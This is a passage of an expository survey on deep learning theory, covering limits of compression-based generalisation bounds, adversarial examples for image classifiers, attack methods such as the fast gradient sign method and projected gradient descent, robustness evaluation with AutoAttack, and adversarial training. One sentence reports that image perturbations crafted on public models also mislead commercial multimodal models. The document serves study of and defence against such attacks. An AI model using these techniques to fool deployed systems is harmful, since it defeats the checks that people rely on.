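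Wilson replies that the choice of language hardly matters, because a translator between two programming languages takes up only kilobytes, while datasets can take up terabytes. This argument works for large collections of text but fails for CIFAR-10, where a single kilobyte adds about 8,000 bits, enough on its own to raise the bound on the gap to 24 percentage points. It also assumes general-purpose languages, but a language that includes a trained model can differ from a plain one by gigabytes.

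Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to fill the gap. One possibility is that the world is simple, which they find too sweeping to explain much. Another is that people collect and organise data in ways that produce simple patterns. A more modest option is to identify the structure of one kind of data at a time. They cite Batterman and Woodward, who argue that photographs have characteristic statistical patterns, including power-law correlations, and that deep networks are well suited to finding them. They also cite Teney and colleagues, who found that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tabular data. This approach is less general than the classical theory, but researchers can test its claims.

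### Where the guarantees stop

Noisy labels limit what any guarantee can achieve. Suppose a share q of the labels in a two-class task is wrong, in both the training and test data. No classifier can be expected to get below a test error of q. A network that fits every training label has zero training error, so the expected gap between its training and test error is at least q, however much data it gets. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that bounds on this gap are vacuous for such networks. That goes too far, because with 5% wrong labels a guarantee of 6% test error would be very informative. But uniform convergence requires the gap to shrink to zero as the training data grows, which can't happen here.

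Compression bounds face a higher floor. A network that fits all the labels must store which ones are wrong, and this takes at least

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits per label on average. The file then grows in proportion to the dataset, so more data does not improve the bound. The theorem that Lamb and colleagues use is tighter than the square-root formula. For a network with zero training error, it gives 1 − exp(−L ln 2 / n), again without the confidence term. These are the lowest test errors that the two versions could certify:

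| Wrong labels, and lowest possible test error | Square-root bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 5% |
| 5% | 32% | 18% |
| 10% | 40% | 28% |
| 20% | 50% | 39% |
| 50% | 59% | 50% |

Both bounds rise with the noise, as they should, and with purely random labels the tighter one exactly equals the error of guessing. But strictly, benign overfitting means having an error close to the one in the first column, and neither bound can guarantee that. Wilson uses the term more loosely, for a model that can fit noise and still predicts well on structured data. His claim that compression bounds account for benign overfitting is reasonable only in this looser sense.

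In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter identified a further obstacle that does not depend on wrong labels. The linear model with one strong direction and many weak ones can illustrate it. Suppose there are 100 training examples with labels +1 and −1, a strong direction with variance 500 that carries the label, and 100,000 weak directions with variance 1. The minimum-norm solution fits every example. A third of each training output comes from the strong direction, and two thirds come from the example's own weak part, which the model has memorised. On a new example, the strong direction still contributes a third, while the memorised parts add only random noise of about 0.02, so the sign of the output is almost always right.

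Reversing the weak part of every training example, while keeping the strong part and the label, gives a mirrored dataset that is exactly as likely as the original, because the weak parts are equally likely to point either way. On each mirrored example, the model's output is a third minus two thirds, which has the wrong sign. The model therefore gets all 100 wrong, even though its error on new data is almost zero.

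Every training set has an equally likely mirror image. Training could just as easily have used the mirror image, and the function it returned would then have had 100% error on the original set, despite a true error close to zero. Uniform convergence therefore fails as badly as it can, even if we count only the functions that training actually returns.

The compression bound also fails for this model. Hoeffding's inequality limits errors in both directions, so a function with a short description can't do far worse on a sample than on new data. This model does, so its description must be long enough to make the bound vacuous. A simplified model that uses only the strong direction needs about 18 bits to specify that direction and its sign. With 100 examples, this gives a bound of 25%, before the confidence term.

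The same may apply to networks. Researchers often prove a guarantee for a compressed or retrained version of a network. This explains why that version predicts well, but not why the details the original memorised do so little harm. In the linear model, the explanation came from calculating the typical effect of the memorised parts on a new example, without any guarantee for the worst case.

### Predicting the typical case

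In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) want to build a theory from calculations of this kind. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with physics. It would predict measurable averages, such as test loss, from the architecture, the data and the training method, and researchers would test these predictions by experiment. They expect accurate predictions for typical cases to be more useful than rigorous bounds for the worst case.

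Their best results on generalisation concern linearised networks, which replace a network's output with the linear approximation that holds for extremely wide networks:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀)

Here w₀ stands for the starting weights, and the entries of the gradient act as the features. Training with small steps on squared errors amounts to kernel regression, with a kernel determined by the architecture. The theory predicts test error from the structure of the inputs and the function to be learned, and its predictions closely match experiments. It also reproduces double descent. But a linearised network tends to need more data than a real one because its features stay fixed.

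The programme can also predict some of what happens during training. Along a direction with curvature c, a step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc, so the weights oscillate more and more widely if c exceeds 2/η. When networks train on the whole dataset at every step, their largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. Theorists can now explain why it stops rising and model the path the weights take, but they cannot yet explain why it rises in realistic networks or why keeping it low sometimes improves generalisation.

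The most useful predictions of test loss for large models are still empirical. Loss falls as a power law when the model, the data or the computation grows, so researchers can measure the trend on small models and extrapolate to larger ones. Simon and colleagues report that no theory lets researchers reliably calculate the exponent in advance for realistic models and data.

They think that accounts based on simplicity and compression are probably right in outline, but that these accounts must specify how training produces simple solutions, and that the answer will depend on the properties of natural data. They list as an open problem whether deep learning minimises any precise measure of complexity. Candidates include Kolmogorov complexity and the size of the weights, but theorists have identified the right measure only in very specific settings.

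## How can an invisible change alter a network's answer?

Adversarial examples almost never turn up in an ordinary test set, so even a theory that predicted average test error exactly would not explain them. Szegedy and colleagues found them by reversing the usual training procedure, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting an image until the network gave a wrong answer they had chosen.

### Searching for the smallest change

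For an image x and a wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that makes the classifier f answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

The last condition keeps the result a valid image. Solving this problem exactly is hard for a neural network, so they minimised a sum instead:

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is low when the network gives the wrong label l a high probability, and c sets how heavily the search penalises changes to the image. If c is too high, the image changes too little to alter the network's answer, but if c is too low, the change is larger than necessary. The researchers varied c to find a small change that still made the network answer l. The search is approximate, so smaller changes may exist.

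They tried this on several small networks for MNIST, on AlexNet, and on a network with about a billion parameters, trained on ten million YouTube images and used as a car detector. Every image they tried had an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. For AlexNet, the average change over 64 images had a standard deviation of 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The paper shows a random selection of the altered images, all of which AlexNet classified as ostriches.

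On MNIST, the researchers measured the average change that reduced a classifier's accuracy on its training images to zero:

| Classifier | Test error | Standard deviation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, very strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |

The networks with hidden layers made far fewer mistakes on ordinary digits than the linear classifiers, but they were about as easy to fool as the linear classifier with weak weight decay. Very strong weight decay more than doubled the change needed to fool a linear classifier, but made it much less accurate.

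The direction of a change matters far more than its size. Targeted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, whereas random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at 51%, even though a person could hardly read the digits any more.

### The same change can fool other networks

If each network had its own accidental weak spots, a change designed for one network would not affect another. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the MNIST training set into two halves. They trained networks A and B, with different layer sizes, on one half, and network C, with the same layer sizes as A, on the other. Then they ran each network on the adversarial examples made for the others, with the changes both at their original size (a standard deviation of about 0.06) and amplified to 0.1.

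| Made for | Tested on | Errors, original size | Errors, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A | 6.3% | 96% |
| A | C | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | C | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise of the same size | All three | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

At their original size, changes made to fool one network seldom fooled another trained on the other half of the data. One reason may be that the smallest successful change takes an image just past the first network's decision boundary, the surface where its answer switches. A second network whose boundary lies slightly further away will still answer correctly. Amplifying the changes takes the images further past the boundary, and up to half of the digits altered this way fooled the other network.

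Transfer was just as uneven between different types of classifier trained on the same data, with error rates from 2% to 87%. Some of these errors were not due to transfer. The linear classifier with very strong weight decay misclassified 21.1% of the examples made for a two-layer network, but it had also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training images.

Even partial transfer shows that adversarial examples are not purely accidents of a single training run. It also means that an attacker does not need access to the network they want to fool. The problem extends beyond image classifiers. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found that subtle image changes made with public models also mislead commercial multimodal models, which answer questions about images in words.

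### Why good test accuracy was misleading

Goodfellow and colleagues compared accurate networks to a "Potemkin village", a convincing façade, because they work on natural images without having learned what defines the classes. People had assumed that an accurate network would also behave sensibly near each example. Goodfellow and colleagues also questioned a common practice in computer vision, using the distance between two images in a network's inner layers to measure how similar they look to people. That measure can't be right in general if the network puts two images that look identical in different classes.

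*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, slides from a 2014 reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, point out that training images are points with big gaps between them. Ordinary training does not reward a network for behaving smoothly in those gaps, so a network can fail there and still do what its designers trained it to do.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, give an extreme example. Suppose a classifier that separates positive numbers from negative ones gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier's test error is zero. But every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, so a tiny change can always produce a mistake.

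Adversarial examples fill large continuous regions. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily in a direction that misleads the network, the network's answer changed and then stayed wrong over a wide range. Random noise misses these regions because it rarely points in such a direction. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare and yet lie close to almost every image, as rational numbers lie close to every real number.

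### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with a linear classifier. Its score for an image x with d values is the weighted sum w·x, and the answer depends on whether the score is above or below a threshold. Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, they should add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. The change is then ε·sign(w), and the score rises by

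ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

If all the weights have the same size m, the weighted sum changes by εmd. No input value moves by more than ε, but all d contributions have the same sign, so they add up.

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each value rises or falls by ε. Most of the contributions cancel. The average effect on the score is zero, and because the tosses are independent, their variances add up to ε²(w₁² + … + w_d²). The typical effect is the square root of that sum, or εm√d for weights of equal size. The targeted change therefore has

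εmd / (εm√d) = √d

times the typical effect of a random change of the same size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the ratio is about 55. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the ratio is about 388. Weights of unequal size reduce it. If they follow a normal distribution, for example, the ratios are about 44 and 310.

In a linear classifier with weights of 0.01, a targeted change of 8/255 to each input value moves the score of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.96, while a random change of the same size typically moves it by 0.017. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a random change has even a quarter of the targeted effect is less than one in 10⁴¹, so testing the classifier with random noise would practically never reveal its weakness to targeted changes.

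Neural networks aren't linear, but researchers design them to be nearly so, because that makes them easier to train. A ReLU unit, for instance, is exactly linear wherever its input is positive. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the loss as a linear function of the image and replaced the weights with the loss's gradient:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

They called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient calculation, while the earlier search needed many. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it made a linear classifier get 99.9% of the images wrong. A deep network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of this size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. On an ImageNet photograph, a change equivalent to the smallest step in an 8-bit file made GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner of the ImageNet competition, classify a panda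 as a gibbon.

The success of such a crude method is evidence that networks are close to linear near ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested radial basis function networks, which respond strongly only near particular points and are far from linear. One such network misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%.

The linear account also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks that learn the same task tend to learn similar weights, so a direction that harms one will often harm another. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples with a deep network and tested them on a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they assigned the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the radial basis function network, the figure was 54.3%. The researchers acknowledged that linearity did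 not explain all of the shared mistakes.

### Random noise and real networks

The same calculation works for L2 distance. The shortest change that crosses a flat boundary is perpendicular to it. In d dimensions, a change in a random direction moves only about 1/√d of its length towards the boundary, so it has to be about √d times as long as the shortest change to cross. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that this also holds approximately for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough.

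To test whether real networks meet this condition, they chose m directions at random and looked for the smallest successful change that combined only those directions. Their theory predicts that this change should be √(d/m) times as large as the smallest change overall, or ten times as large with 1% of the directions. In tests on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the average size was never more than 10% above the prediction, even with only 1% of the directions. The boundaries of these networks must therefore be fairly flat near ordinary images.

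This helps explain the MNIST result. A targeted change with a standard deviation of 0.06 over 784 pixels has a length of about 1.7. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 has a length of 28, but it typically moves the image only about 1 unit in any given direction, too little to reach the nearest boundary of an average digit. The noise still causes a mistake about half the time, perhaps because there are nine wrong classes and some digits lie much closer to a boundary than others.

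Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared random changes with targeted ones. They trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and, for each vulnerable image, found the smallest targeted change that altered the network's answer. Then they tried 2,000 random changes per image at each of several sizes, up to ten times as large as the targeted one. Most images kept their correct label, even when the noise made the object hard for a person to make out.

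Adding random noise to the training images does not solve the problem either. Sutton and colleagues found that it greatly lowered accuracy without making the networks much harder to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues tried two kinds of noise and got error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% on adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for ordinary training.

### What the linear explanation leaves out

The factor of √d compares a targeted change with a random one. It does not determine how large a targeted change must be, relative to the image, to alter the answer, and that relative size determines whether the change is visible. Tanay and Griffin point out that the score w·x also grows in proportion to the number of pixels. With ten times as many pixels, a change of ε per pixel moves the score ten times as far, but the score also starts about ten times as far from the threshold.

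They showed this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and training linear classifiers to tell threes from sevens. To fool the classifier on 99% of the digits, they needed an average change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes. The number of pixels, d, had grown by a factor of 51, and √d had grown from 28 to 200, but the changes were just as visible.

A linear classifier with many inputs need not have adversarial examples. In another test by Tanay and Griffin, the images had 10,000 pixels. The left half was random noise in both classes, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and separated the classes perfectly. Its answer changes only when the right half is shifted past mid-grey, where a person would also hesitate about the class.

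Linear classifiers trained to tell threes from sevens fail differently from deep networks. The change that fools them is plainly visible and looks like an average three with an average seven subtracted from it, whereas the change that fools a deep network on ImageNet is invisible in the image and, viewed alone, looks like meaningless fine-grained noise.

So linearity and high dimension alone do not make a classifier easy to fool, but a linear classifier is easy to fool if the average images of the two classes are very close together. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an artificial example in which the two averages are 0.2 apart in the L2 norm, however many pixels the images have. If a linear classifier makes no mistakes on this task, the images are on average at most 0.1 from its boundary. With 2,500 pixels, random noise has to be at least 15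 times as large as the smallest targeted change to have a similar effect. The classes differ only slightly in each pixel, so the classifier has to add up many pixels to tell them apart reliably.

The linear account does not show whether deep networks rely on such weak signals in photographs, which also contain stronger ones, or why training would lead them to do so.

### Robust accuracy and how to measure it

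To compare networks, researchers fix a perturbation budget ε and a norm. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every change within the budget:

robust accuracy = share of test images x for which f(x′) = y whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

When ε = 0, this is ordinary test accuracy. The usual ε for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the L∞ norm, so each colour value can change by up to 8 on its scale of 0 to 255.

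Nobody can check every change. Each of the 3,072 values can move up or down by as many as 8 steps, which gives 17 options per value and about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible images. Researchers therefore search for a harmful change with an attack. The most popular one, projected gradient descent or PGD, repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps:

x ← clip(x + α·sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y)))

Here α is the step size, and clipping moves any value that has gone over the budget back to the limit.

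A successful attack on an image shows that the network is not robust there, but a better attack might still succeed where one has failed. The share of images that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that one successful attack is enough to defeat a defence, whereas the defence's designer has to show that no attack can succeed.

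For some networks, a mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested an MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% for changes of up to 0.3. Their attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two numbers. At the time, networks with such proofs were much less robust on CIFAR-10 than the best networks without them.

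### Defences that only appeared to work

An attack that follows the gradient will fail if the gradient is useless, even when harmful changes are easy to find by other means. Many defences worked only by making the gradient useless. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a new attack defeated defensive distillation, once the leading defence, within a year.

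Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. Some of these defences cleaned up each image before classifying it, using a step that had no usable gradient. Since cleaning changes an image only slightly, the researchers kept the step when calculating the network's answer but treated it as if it did nothing when calculating the gradient. Other defences altered the image or the network at random, so the gradient was different each time, and the researchers averaged it over many random draws. Six of the seven defences failed completely, with accuracies of 9% or less, and the seventh failed in part.

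The paper also lists warning signs. One is that an attack with no limit on the size of the change sometimes fails, which should be impossible because the attacker could replace the whole image. Many researchers then treated the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that this is not proof, because the signs do not cover every case.

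Gradients can also disappear by accident. With the usual loss, the gradient shrinks to zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. Multiplying all of a network's final scores by 1,000 leaves every answer the same, but it can push that probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, and PGD then can't tell which way to change the input.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to catch such failures without adjustment for each defence. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail:

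- a version of PGD that chooses its own step size
- the same method with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores
- an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses a boundary
- an attack that tries random changes to square patches and uses no gradients

They ran it on 49 published models with no random components. All but one had lower robust accuracy than their designers reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One model's robust accuracy fell from 31.4% to zero.

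The k-winners-take-all defence shows why it matters to use a variety of attacks. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the network's output jumps unpredictably when the image changes slightly. The boundary-crossing attack fooled it on no extra images, leaving its accuracy at 79.28%. The attack without gradients cut its accuracy to 20.44%, and all four attacks together cut it to 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% its designers had reported.

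AutoAttack is the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it that way. Its results are also upper bounds on a model's robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences, nearly all of which their designers had already tested with tailored attacks. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the designers' own, but no single attack would have worked against all thirteen. The researchers concluded that nobody can fully automate this kind of testing. The leaderboard's maintainers, in *RobustBench*, therefore welcome results from tailored attacks, especially where AutoAttack may have overestimated a model's robustness.

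Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack has already altered, has held up much better than the other defences. Its best-known version had a robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10 in the tests by Athalye and colleagues, and AutoAttack lowered this only to 44%. In *Auto-ART* (2026), ten models from the leaderboard had robust accuracies between 43.21% and 70.69% at the same budget.

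## Can training remove the sensitivity?

Adversarial training trains a network on the most misleading versions of its training images that the perturbation budget allows, instead of on the images themselves. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a simple form of it in 2014, using the fast gradient sign method. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used a stronger attack, and its networks have largely held up in later tests. Adversarial training makes networks much harder to fool, but even the best ones fail on about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images, and nearly all of them are less accurate on ordinary images.

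### Training on the worst case

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one problem inside another:

choose w to minimise E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ; w), y) ]

The inner problem is to find the change δ that raises the loss on image x the most. The outer problem is to find weights w that keep this worst loss low on average. For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 in the L∞ norm, each training step went as follows:

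1. Take a batch of training images and add a random change within the budget to each.
2. Take seven steps of projected gradient descent, with a step size of 2/255.
3. Hold the altered images fixed and update the weights to lower the loss on them.

The next time an image comes up, the search starts again, because the updated network has different weak spots.

Step 3 treats δ as fixed, even though changing the weights also changes which δ is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the search finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth, because the slope of the worst-case loss is then the same as if δ stayed fixed. Neither condition holds exactly for a ReLU network, but in practice the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

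The search could also get stuck and miss much worse changes. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but the losses were almost the same, with no outliers.

Training against a weak attack isn't enough to make a network robust. When Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with the fast gradient sign method at the full budget, it learned to recognise the narrow set of images this method produces and had no resistance to projected gradient descent. The network also has to be large. Small networks that could learn to classify digits under normal training gave every image the same label when trained against projected gradient descent. The researchers explain that keeping a whole box around each training image on the correct side takes a more complicated boundary than separating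 the images alone.

These are the accuracies of their main networks, in per cent:

| Test images | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.8 | 87.3 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6 | 56.1 |
| Strongest projected gradient descent | 89.3 | 45.8 |
| Projected gradient descent on a separately trained copy | 95.7 | 64.2 |

With ordinary training, the CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% on unaltered images, so adversarial training cost it about 8 percentage points.

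### What robustness costs

Searching for a harmful input change requires a new gradient at every step of the search. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose by comparing 186 of them from RobustBench with ordinary networks, matching the architecture as closely as possible. The table gives averages in per cent, with the loss in percentage points.

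| Dataset and budget | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 |

For CIFAR-100, the loss falls to 14 points if the comparison includes only exact matches. Only two robust models beat their matched network, each by about 0.4 points. The comparison may understate the loss, because many of the robust models trained on millions of extra images.

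Without adversarial training, robust accuracy is usually close to zero. RobustBench lists an ordinary Wide ResNet with 94.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% robust accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of nearly all classifiers without such training to below 10%.

### Why robustness and accuracy can conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that some of this loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. They prove it for an artificial task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The first feature of each input equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is only weakly related to y, with a normal distribution of mean ηy and variance 1, where η is tiny.

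With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The first feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

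No classifier can do well by both measures. If the attacker reverses the weak features of an input whose first feature is correct, the result looks just like an unaltered input from the other class whose first feature is wrong. The classifier has to give both the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. Such inputs make up 95% of the attacked data but only 5% of the ordinary data. Each percentage point of ordinary accuracy that the classifier gives up can therefore gain it at most 19 points of robust accuracy:

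robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × ordinary error

A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy. More training data would not help, because the conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy is in the task itself.

Adversarial training finds the robust solution. In a linear classifier, a weight w on a weak feature adds 0.03w on average to the correct class's score but lets the attacker subtract 0.06w. Adversarial training therefore removes the weak features and keeps the first feature.

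Classifying photographs may not resemble this task. People recognise objects in photographs accurately and are hard to fool, which suggests that a classifier could be both accurate and hard to fool. Tsipras and colleagues answer that networks beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may rely on such patterns and lose accuracy without them.

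Their experiments suggest that the effect of adversarial training on ordinary accuracy depends on the amount of data. With few training images, adversarial training raised accuracy, especially on MNIST, much as random cropping does. With more images, ordinary training gave higher accuracy.

### Why robust learning needs more data

A lack of data can also keep robust accuracy low. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found that a Wide ResNet could fit the entire CIFAR-10 training set even under attack, but classified only 47% of the attacked test images correctly, compared with about 87% of unaltered test images. Robust accuracy was low because the network generalised poorly, with a gap of about 50 percentage points between training and test accuracy under attack.

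Schmidt and colleagues explain how this can happen with another artificial task, in which the two classes are normally distributed around opposite centres. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single training example, multiplied by its label, gives a good set of weights for a linear classifier. On a new input, the weighted sum averages about 10,000 in the direction of the correct class, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier makes about one mistake in 20,000.

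But these weights are mostly noise, and an attacker can exploit all of them. With a budget of 0.25, the attacker can lower the weighted sum by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' sizes, or about 10,200, which makes the classifier wrong more than half the time. Averaging four training examples halves the noise in the weights, which reduces the attacker's effect to about 5,400. The classifier is then wrong on about 3 in 10,000 attacked inputs.

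If the noise grows with d so that one example remains just enough for ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy requires ε²√d examples, up to a constant factor. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can achieve this with many fewer.

The kind of data matters too. If every feature is either +1 or −1, a classifier can round each value before using it, which removes any small change. Robust learning then needs no more data than ordinary learning. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and adding a rounding step to an ordinary network gave robustness close to the best known at a budget of 0.1. Robustness on MNIST is therefore a poor guide to robustness on photographs.

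### How far extra data helps

The additional examples don't need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, divide the problem in two:

robust error ≤ ordinary error + share of inputs on which an attack can change the answer

To reduce the last term, the network only has to give the same answer before and after the attack, even if that answer is wrong. In their theory, robust learning needs only slightly more labelled examples than ordinary learning if there is enough unlabelled data.

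Generated images also work. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained an image transformer on different mixtures of CIFAR-10 and 50 million images generated by a diffusion model. They measured robust accuracy with 40 steps of projected gradient descent.

| Generated share of the training images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
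|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Both accuracies rose by about 17 points, so most of this network's poor performance came from too little data, not from a conflict between the two goals. Transformers need more data than convolutional networks, but convolutional networks also benefit from extra data. RobustBench lists a Wide ResNet with 85.31% ordinary and 57.09% robust accuracy. A shallower Wide ResNet trained by the same method with 20 million generated images reached 92.16% and 67.73%.

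More data doesn't always close the gap between robust and ordinary networks. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that more data can widen it. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, no amount of data resolves the conflict between robustness and accuracy. For photographs, the evidence suggests that the trade-off is smaller than early results indicated, but doesn't show that there is none.

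### Is there a ceiling near 90%?

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far larger networks and more generated images could raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million images, and fitted formulas such as

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays constant. The researchers fitted A, B, E and the exponents, and also adjusted for the quality of the generated images.

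The formulas implied that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on datasets that were too small. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a network with 79 million parameters that reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the previous 267-million-parameter model, using the same amount of computation. With more computation, they reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images.

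Even with perfect generated images, the fitted curve levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the study's best network, so the exact level at which the curve flattens is uncertain.

To see whether people would do better, three of the researchers classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had got wrong. On average, they got about 64% right. If they had also recognised the other 7,371 images, their accuracy on the full test set would have been 90.46%. They did much better on the unaltered versions of the same 2,629 images, so the attack caused many of their mistakes.

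Bartoldson and colleagues used these answers and GPT-4's to judge that 727 of the images no longer fitted their labels. Some had become unrecognisable. In 39% of the 727, most people made the same mistake as the network, for instance because a horse now looked like another animal. A network that gives the original label to such an image is marked correct for an answer that most people would call wrong.

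These images account for only 28% of the network's mistakes. Without them, its robust accuracy rises to 79.49%, while the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. The match between the two figures of 90% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study had only three participants, all from the research team, and the altered images came from an attack on one network. An attack on a more robust network would produce different images, which might include more or fewer invalid ones.

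### The best result so far

A larger transformer by Wu and colleagues appears to have the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, 74.97%, with 95.76% accuracy on unaltered images. The robust figure was measured with AutoAttack, so it is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy. As of April 2026, RobustBench did not list the network, and its top entry was still the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues.

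*MeanSparse* (2024) takes a trained robust network and adds a step that suppresses small variations in the features. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is higher, at 75.28%, but the step seems to have hindered the attack without making the network more robust. When the attacker replaces the step's gradient with an approximation, robust accuracy drops to 73.10%, which is below that of the network without the step.

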